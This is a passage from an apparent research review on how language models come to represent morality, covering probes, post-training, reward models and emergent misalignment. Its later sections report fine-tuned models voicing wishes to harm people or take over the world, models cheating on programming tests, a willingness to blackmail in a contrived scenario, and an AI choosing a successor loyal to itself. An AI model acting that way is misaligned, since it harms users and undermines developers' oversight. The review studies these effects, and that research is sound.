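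The order in the table matches that of the word-count baselines: the easier it is to separate the sentences by vocabulary, the sooner the probe succeeds. The order alone therefore doesn't show that the model learns moral words first and moral meaning later. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and uses a different test to argue for combined meaning.

The combined-word sentences came in four types, which varied the motive for an act, the person it affected, its consequence, or the roles of the people involved. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost none of their contrasting words. A probe that had only learned to label "protect" as good and "humiliate" as bad would have no basis for classifying a secret that keeps a sister "safe" or "hurt". In the finished model, the probe scored 84.8% on the unseen type. The word-count classifier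 scored 59.8% on the same test, slightly below its 63% when trained on all four types.

The activations therefore contain more than a list of words, but they may not contain moral meaning in the full sense. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are all unpleasant words. A language model represents this similarity, which a word-count classifier cannot, so a probe could transfer from one word to another on pleasantness alone. But pleasantness would give the wrong answer on some pairs. Giving bread to a "hungry" stranger is kinder than giving it to a "wealthy" one, though "hungry" is the less pleasant word. The probe scored at least 80% on each of the four types, including the one with such pairs, so pleasantness is unlikely to explain everything. A classifier that used each word's typical meaning, but not how the words combine, would be a fairer baseline than word counts.

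The transfer test also gives somewhat different dates. Transfer accuracy was at chance before training, passed 70% by step 3,000 and levelled off at about 82% around step 9,000. However it is measured, most of the change happened early. Step 36,000 is about 76 billion tokens into training, so step 1,000 comes after roughly 2 billion, about 0.1% of the text the finished model was trained on. That is very little for a language model, but it is still some 70 times the number of words a three-year-old has heard, so the early date does not show that a child's experience would be enough.

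The relations between the foundations formed over about the same period. When the model's weights were random, the six foundation probes scored 51%, close to guessing, and their directions had an average similarity of 0.06. According to the later study by Reblitz-Richardson, the similarity rose to 0.34 by step 5,000 and then fell slowly to 0.29, while accuracy hardly changed. The model therefore learned something common to all six foundations during training, and its representations of them then became slightly less similar.

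Once the probe's accuracy is near its ceiling, it can't show much about later training, so Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise had to be added to the activations to make the probe fail. This noise tolerance fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, which suggested that the moral distinctions were becoming fragile. But when Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the size of each layer's activations, the tolerance instead rose from 13.8 to 15.0. The remaining evidence for change late in this period is the slow separation of the moral foundations.

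### Probes that depend on the benchmark

A probe may learn the format of its training examples instead of their moral content. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) give an example in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*. They trained probes on each of the five parts of the ETHICS benchmark in six models, several of them chat models, and tested each probe on the other four parts. In the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on deontology scored 67% on virtue, while one trained on commonsense morality scored 51% on justice, barely better than chance. Xu and colleagues argue that if the model had a single good–bad direction, the probes would have transferred equally well to every part.

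Uneven transfer between the parts of ETHICS doesn't show that a model represents the moral theories separately, because it could reflect differences in the questions and their formats. A deontology item may involve judging whether an excuse is reasonable, while a virtue item involves judging whether a character trait fits a person's behaviour. "Cruel" can be the correct answer to a virtue item, so even a direction that perfectly separated good from bad would not solve it.

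After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran further checks, and the results counted against their own interpretation. When they reworded the scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the original and reworded versions correlated only weakly. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether a model preferred option A or option B, but did not make its ethical answers more accurate. They concluded that the probes had partly learned the benchmark's templates.

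The second check is weaker evidence against a moral direction than it seems. Steering pushes every scenario the same way, so even a real moral direction might make a model condemn innocent and guilty acts alike, with no gain in accuracy. The shift between A and B does suggest a problem, because there is no obvious reason why steering along a moral direction would favour one answer position. The low agreement between paraphrases is more serious, because a probe that changes its prediction when only the wording changes hasn't found a representation of what happened.

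The studies of foundations are less vulnerable to this objection, though not immune. The directions that Yu and colleagues took from vignettes worked weakly on Reddit posts. Reblitz-Richardson tested the foundation directions on longer stories about dilemmas, and the moral story in a pair still scored higher than its neutral partner more than 90% of the time. The directions were much less reliable at classifying a story on its own. With the original probes' cut-off between moral and neutral, accuracy was only 61% in the 1B model and 54% in the 7B model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also generated both the original sentences and the stories, so they may share habits of phrasing.

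### Whether models use the directions

Yu and colleagues steered all 14 models along each of the five directions and measured the effect on the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Base models don't reliably answer questionnaires, so the researchers calculated the average rating implied by the probabilities a model assigned to the ratings 1 to 5. They tried seven steering strengths, from −20% to +20% of the activations' usual size. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose almost linearly with steering strength. Both exceptions were in a post-trained Qwen model, so steering worked for all five foundations in every base model.

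Here too, Yu and colleagues tried every layer and counted a combination as a success if at least one layer gave a nearly straight line in the right direction. Such a line is evidence that the direction has an effect, but the effect can be tiny, as it was in some base models. The slope they give for base Llama 3.1 8B implies that the strongest push moved the average rating by about 0.08 of a point on a five-point scale, compared with 0.28 in the chat version. For Mistral 7B, the corresponding figures are 0.03 and 0.52. The Qwen base models, however, responded two to four times as strongly as their post-trained versions.

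The main result also doesn't show that each direction affects only its own foundation. Yu and colleagues report only the score for the matching foundation, and they report no comparison with random directions. If adding the care direction made a model choose higher ratings in general, its care score would rise, but so would its scores for loyalty and the other foundations.

Their additional experiment is more informative. They steered the models along the direction from authority to care and used a different questionnaire, which measures general values such as tradition and concern for others. They corrected the answers for any overall tendency towards high or low ratings. The theory predicts that steering towards care will raise three of the scores and lower another three. Five of the seven base models moved as predicted on all six scores, base Qwen3 30B on one, and base Mistral 7B on none.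 Two of the scores are summaries that include others, so six correct predictions are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be. On a question about political views, only three base models shifted as expected. Still, an increase in all ratings could not have produced the pattern in the five successful models.

Reblitz-Richardson reports preliminary interventions on OLMo 2 7B that also changed the model's text in the expected way. But the interventions were not compared with random directions, and the largest effects came at strengths far outside the normal range of the activations. So the evidence that base models use moral directions is promising in several models but slight in others, and it comes mostly from questionnaires. It would be stronger if steering along the care direction changed a model's prediction of what happens next in a story, because base models are trained to predict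 how text continues.

### Categories without verdicts

These studies support recognition more strongly than the other two meanings of moral structure. Base models distinguish moral sentences from closely matched neutral ones early in pretraining, and vocabulary does not fully explain this ability. Support for organisation is partial. The foundations are distinguishable and share a component, but their arrangement does not match moral foundations theory and seems to depend on the sentences researchers use. It is also unclear whether the shared component is moral or emotional.

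These studies come closest to a moral rule with a set of 300 dilemmas in which two foundations conflict. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the 15 possible pairs of foundations and measured how much of the probe's direction could be made by combining the directions of the two foundations involved. On average, about 9% could, compared with 4% for combinations of foundations that were not involved. The two relevant foundations usually contributed about equally.

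Reblitz-Richardson interprets the equal contributions as a sign that the model represents the moral conflict itself before any judgment about it. We would also expect equal contributions from a model that merely registered both topics. The remaining 91% could include features of a conflict, such as trade-offs and tension, but it could equally reflect a difference in style, since the dilemmas are short stories and the original sentences are plain statements. Reblitz-Richardson found that this difference explains why the dilemma directions formed their own group.

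In one of the dilemmas, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours of agony. The probes can show that a base model associates the sentence with both care and authority. A moral grammar would also have to judge the nurse's act from the nurse's intention, the patient's consent and the likely results. The probes were trained only to tell such sentences from neutral ones, so they could succeed even if the model did not represent whether the nurse was right.

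## What later training adds or changes

A base model can connect the nurse's act with both care and authority and still have no settled way of answering a user who asks what the nurse should do. Developers give it one in post-training. The same experiment can look like evidence that post-training elicits moral structure the base model already had or that it instills new structure, so we need to know which observations would favour each explanation.

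### Telling eliciting from instilling

The amount of data used in later training is one clue to whether the training added an ability or elicited one the model already had. A model can learn from a few dozen examples which of its abilities to use, as GPT-3 did when it judged the Delphi project's situations, but those examples can't contain much information about morality. A little data can still teach something simple, such as the assistant's name or a habit of refusing, so needing little data is good evidence of eliciting only when the resulting change is complicated.

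Researchers can also look for moral structure before post-training. If Internal Coherence Maximization recovers human verdicts from a base model, or a probe finds a moral distinction in its activations, post-training did not create that knowledge. Failing to find it is weaker evidence that it is absent, because the search method may be poor.

A third test is to train two copies of a model towards opposite values. If one copy needs ten examples to favour honesty and the other needs ten thousand to favour lying, the model was already inclined towards honesty. If both learn equally fast, it had no such inclination, though it might still represent the difference between honesty and lying.

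Finally, researchers can continue training the model on something unrelated and see whether the change lasts. A change that quickly disappears was probably shallow, but one that lasts is harder to interpret, because it may have gone deep or may have matched tendencies the model already had.

These tests can disagree because some measure knowledge and others measure disposition. A con artist knows what people count as betrayal. A base model that can predict a victim's anger has similar knowledge, and can use it just as well to write the con artist's next lie. An assistant that refuses to help with the fraud also has a disposition to act on that knowledge. The same post-training examples could therefore elicit a model's moral knowledge and instil its disposition.

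### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on only 1,000 examples and got a capable assistant, which they called LIMA. They proposed what became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving long after the first thousand examples, which it shouldn't do if the model had already learned the ability in pretraining.

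Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute comes from vague terms such as "knowledge". They replace these with a measurement,

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T,

where the program can use a model's weights θ for free. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. It stores any text in a form compressed by the model itself, so text that the model already predicts well takes up little room. On this definition, the hypothesis claims that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the published lengths are upper limits.

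The three base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised OLMo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Pretraining was essential. OLMo3-7B reached 67.6% after pretraining, but with random weights it never got above 1.1%, however long the program.

But the last improvements required very large programs. The base version of SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference to the scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes existing abilities much easier to reach. They acknowledge that both models' post-training included training data for this benchmark, which could explain part of the result.

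None of their tasks was moral, and program length would be a poor measure of moral disposition. "Choose the act that people would praise" is about as short as "choose the act that people would condemn", and a model that has learned which acts people condemn could follow either instruction. A short program would therefore show that the model had this knowledge, but not that it tended to use it well.

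Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested a narrower idea of superficiality by changing only the model's output layer, which turns its final activations into probabilities for the next token. This made base models safe and non-toxic on their tests, but the models still fell short on mathematics and on questions about common misconceptions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that the method gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, so its failure on mathematics doesn't show that the ability was missing. Its success on safety is more informative, since the rest of the network was unchanged. Even so, a model can do well on a safety test by refusing many requests, which requires less moral knowledge than explaining what is wrong with them.

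### Post-training as the choice of a character

A base model can continue a sermon or a villain's speech, so it has a disposition for each character rather than one of its own. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, build on this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. In their account, each training example is evidence about the assistant's character.

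We can write this as an ordinary update of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(answer | malicious) / P(answer | conscientious).

Suppose the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the assistant is conscientious. Suppose also that a conscientious programmer leaves a security hole in 2% of answers and a malicious one in 80%. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of malice by 40, so after three the odds are 64 to 1 that the assistant is malicious. Real training changes the weights gradually and needs many more examples, but the arithmetic shows how training on code could change a model's general conduct.

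The formula also explains inoculation prompting. If the user asks for insecure code, a conscientious programmer and a malicious one are about equally likely to provide it, so providing it barely changes the odds. Marks and colleagues report that adding such a request to the training prompts prevents broad misconduct, even though the model still trains on the same insecure code.

They also cite evidence from inside models. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work on its post-trained version too, so many features seem to keep their meaning. Some features are active when people in ordinary text are sarcastic or sycophantic, and when researchers add these features to the assistant's activations, it behaves that way too.

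The account is hard to refute, because almost any behaviour would suit some character. Marks and colleagues admit that it is often hard to tell whether a behaviour counts for or against their model, and they are unsure how complete the model is. The account also doesn't settle whether post-training brings out a character learned in pretraining or instils a new one, since enough refinement could produce a character that never appeared in the training text. Anthropic's summary of the work describes human-like behaviour as the default, not something developers have to instil, but this default doesn't guarantee good conduct, because cruelty is human-like too.

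### Where a model's stances come from

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families through post-training. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic.

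Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Another copy, fine-tuned on the synthetic dataset Alpaca, hardly became more neutral, but its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15. These changes matched the data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca answers were supportive. Both datasets were made to train models to follow instructions, not to teach them a position on immigration.

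Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimisation with two popular datasets and report minimal further change. That holds for most of their results on abortion, but some of the other shifts were substantial. One method, SimPO, raised the probability of supporting action on climate change by 0.27, and another, PPO, raised it by 0.20. They explain that the effect was generally small because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed more in length or tone, so the data did little to favour one stance over another.

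To test this explanation, they used a language model to write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained one copy of a model to prefer the supporting answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. This time the training method mattered a great deal. On immigration, DPO, which trains directly on pairs of answers, raised Llama 3 3B's probability of support by 0.53 when support was preferred, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when opposition was preferred. SimPO raised the probability of support by 0.15. PPO had almost no effect in either direction, probably because it penalises departures from the starting model. Weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts.

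Training the models towards one stance was therefore easier than training them towards the other, at least partly because earlier fine-tuning had already made support more likely than opposition. Bhatia and colleagues did not try to separate this effect from that of pretraining. Fine-tuning changed which position the models gave when a user asked about immigration. It did not have to teach them either position, because the base models could surely write arguments for both. It seems to have elicited the content of the positions but instilled the preference between them.

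*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind, reports a similar pattern in much larger models. The team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning. On tests involving moral dilemmas about AI conduct, harmful requests and cheating at programming tasks, these models behaved much like the finished versions. The team limits the claim to Gemini. The result fits the earlier finding that supervised fine-tuning reshaped models' representations of ethical theories while preference training did not.

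In a follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, the Google DeepMind team reports that filtering out the training examples that display a trait often works surprisingly badly as a way to remove it. The traits they examined included negative emotion and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived scenario. A trait that survives filtering could come from pretraining, or the remaining examples could suggest a character that has it.

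### Leanings that survive preference training

Base models also have their own leanings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten reward models, which score answers during preference optimisation and are usually built from existing language models. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used the models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preferences, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

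Llama-based reward models systematically favoured words about achievement and ability, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships. For positive questions, the Llama group also ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma group words about care, loyalty and sanctity. The differences in moral foundations were less consistent for negative questions, such as "what is the worst thing ever?" Gemma-based models ranked loyalty words higher for both kinds of question, which looks more like a bias towards the words themselves than an endorsement of loyalty.

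Christian and colleagues found the same contrast between achievement and relationships in the word probabilities of the pretrained Llama and Gemma models. They then trained new reward models on identical data. The gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed with more comparisons, and most of it was gone after roughly 100,000. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both at that point. Because the new reward models started from chat versions, the training runs alone can't show whether the differences came from pretraining or from the developers' own post-training. Combined with the results from the pretrained models, they make it likely that some leanings begin in pretraining and persist through training on a good deal of preference data.

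Finished assistants differ in their moral emphasis too. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 of Clifford and colleagues' short vignettes. In one, a student copies a classmate's exam answers. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Kirgis compared the models' ratings with those of American adults in the original survey.

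The models ranked the kinds of violation in roughly the same order as people. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The largest difference was on loyalty, especially for OpenAI's models. Models from the same company tended to resemble one another. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

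Kirgis suggests that loyalty may suffer because it often conflicts with honesty, which developers train directly. That is plausible, but the study can't show which stage of training caused the differences. A company's more capable models are usually its newer ones, with different pretraining text and post-training, so capability may not be the cause. The human ratings were also about ten years old.

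One of Kirgis's results fits moral foundations theory better than the measurements of activations do. Models that were strict about loyalty also tended to be strict about authority and sanctity, as the theory predicts for these three "binding" foundations. Yu and colleagues, however, found that most models represent sanctity differently from the other two. The two results are compatible, because a company's policies could make its models stricter or more lenient about all three foundations even if the models represent them differently.

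### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and others fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. Other narrow datasets have the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that, on prompts about unrelated subjects, 27% of a model's answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on medical or sports data, and 35% after fine-tuning on financial data.

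A set of coding examples doesn't show that someone who writes insecure code also wants power over humanity, so the model must have connected the two before fine-tuning. Suppose it has a direction in its activations that separates ill-intentioned from well-intentioned text. Fine-tuning can then make every insecure answer more probable by moving all the model's activations a little along that direction. To change only the model's code, fine-tuning would also have to make the shift depend on the subject, which is a more complicated change. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) stated the result in the title of a talk, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*.

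Some evidence supports the idea that the relevant structure exists before narrow fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used models' activations on test prompts, recorded before that fine-tuning, to predict how well aligned the answers to different prompts would be afterwards. This worked with activations from both pretrained and chat models. However, if some topics tend to produce worse answers, the predictions may have relied on little more than each prompt's topic.

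*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers controlled the pretraining data. They used artificial tasks, each with an "aligned" and a "misaligned" version, and later fine-tuned models on the misaligned version of one task. For a hard task, the misalignment spread further to other subjects when the pretraining data had contained more misaligned examples. The ratio of this spread to the change on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. For an easy task, the pretraining mixture made little difference. So earlier exposure can make narrow training generalise more widely, at least when the behaviour is hard to learn, though these tasks had no moral content.

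Moral content may not be necessary for the effect in language models. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes fine-tuning on harmless but unusual preferences. After training on aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of coherent answers (54 of 918) were misaligned, and after training on scatological ones, 4.5% were. An earlier study found 4.0% after training on bad code, so low rates of misalignment may show only that fine-tuning has disturbed the model's usual behaviour. The rates of about 30% after training on medical, financial and sports data are harder to explain this way, although the studies used different models and prompts.

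#### Moral foundations before and after

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, measured how fine-tuning changes a model's moral foundations. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1, all finished assistants rather than base models, on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code. They then tried to reverse the effects by training on correct answers or secure code.

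At each stage, the researchers scored the harmfulness of the models' answers from 0 to 1, counting only the worst of ten answers to each prompt. They also gave the models the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire and scaled the results so that −0.5 meant full agreement with the original model's side of each foundation, such as care, and 0.5 with the opposite side, such as harm. The table gives averages over the three models.

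| Training data and measure | Original | Misaligned | Realigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia: moral foundations | −0.17 | 0.09 | −0.30 |
| Code: harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code: moral foundations | −0.17 | −0.29 | −0.12 |

Vaugrante and colleagues say the trivia models moved towards the opposite pole of each foundation. The models did move in that direction, but 0.09 is close to the midpoint, so on average they were nearer to indifference than to an inverted morality. A simpler explanation for the shift is that a model that has learned to give wrong answers may also give a wrong answer to "does this statement describe you?"

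A model's self-reported values can evidently improve while its behaviour stays bad. After realignment, the trivia models' scores on the moral foundations questionnaire were further towards the original side than at the start, yet their answers were still much more harmful than the original models'. The code models became more harmful while their scores moved away from the opposite pole. The questionnaire may also be a poor measure of a model's values, as Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge, because some of its items are ambiguous.

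Realignment worked best on the largest model, whose harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18 after the trivia training. Both rounds of training probably left the model's knowledge of harm in place and changed how the model used it. If the wrong answers had erased that knowledge, 800 correct trivia answers could hardly have restored it.

#### The same breadth in the other direction

Training a model to behave well in one narrow subject can also improve its conduct in others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the same amount of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers. One model's training was 5% conversations about health, with rewards for traits such as honesty and caution. That model did better than the other on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its scores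 across all 19 were an average of 11.3 percentage points higher. On programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating, it avoided cheating 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the other model.

The rewards seem to have mattered more than the conversations. In a separate experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations, on many subjects, to train one model with rewards for good conduct and another with rewards for general helpfulness. The first improved on seven of ten tests, while the second did not improve significantly on any.

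These results support the idea that models have a shared representation of good and bad conduct, but such a representation doesn't determine how a model will act. If adding a direction to a model's activations makes its conduct worse, subtracting it should make its conduct better, and training can shift the model either way. A model also needs much the same knowledge to avoid deceiving people as to deceive them well. Broad generalisation is therefore good evidence that a model represents many kinds of misconduct as related, but it doesn't show that the model was disposed to avoid them.

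These experiments also don't show that it is equally easy to make a model behave better or worse. Researchers induced misalignment with a few hundred or a few thousand examples, while the OpenAI team used part of a long training run. The starting points also differed, since a well-behaved assistant has much more room to get worse than to get better.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether good conduct lasts when models are fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. On the misalignment questions from Betley's work, scored from 0 to 1, a model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning lost 0.36 points, and the model rewarded for good conduct lost 0.08. On a test of health advice, they lost similar amounts, 0.35 and 0.31. The rewarded model learned to give bad medical advice but mostly did not become worse in other ways. But the comparison model had received less training overall,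 so the protection could have come from reinforcement learning in general.

### Changing what models read about AI

Changing the pretraining text is another way to find out what pretraining contributes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One version used ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For the last two, they added synthetic articles, stories and textbook chapters, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one version and well for the other. They tested the models with questions in which an AI assistant had to choose between two actions, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or to itself.

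| Pretraining text | Bad choices, subjects covered by the synthetic documents | Bad choices, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Stories of good AI reduced bad choices by 36 percentage points, while stories of bad AI increased them by only 6. The model trained on stories of bad AI did no worse than a model choosing at random, which would make the bad choice half the time. Both kinds of document had a larger effect on the base model when Tice and colleagues added them near the end of pretraining.

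This is not enough evidence to conclude that models are naturally inclined towards good conduct. The version trained on ordinary text chose badly almost half the time, so it can't have had a strong inclination to choose well. The documents also taught the models how a kind of character, the AI system, behaves, rather than what is right. They changed which choice the models expected an AI assistant to make. All four versions might have agreed about which option people would approve of, but the researchers did not test this.

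The benefit lasted through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained on stories of good AI. Even the version trained on stories of bad AI ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. If so, a model can benefit from learning about wrongdoing before it learns to avoid it, which is further evidence that knowing about wrongdoing is distinct from being disposed to it. But documents depicting misbehaviour did make the post-trained model worse when they were added late in pretraining.

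Each version came from a single training run, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task. There were also far more documents than LIMA's 1,000 examples, with about 2,800 for each question they covered. However, adding half a billion tokens of these documents in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as spreading ten times as many throughout. After post-training, the late version chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the version trained on them throughout.

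Tice and colleagues found that the documents about well-behaved AI did not protect models against emergent misalignment. Ordinary later training can also weaken values that developers aren't trying to remove, depending partly on what it teaches. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) examined models that had learned compassion for animals from documents added late in pretraining. Further training in helpfulness weakened that compassion, while further training in programming preserved it. The result held for two datasets and two training methods, and the effect on compassion appeared in every language tested.
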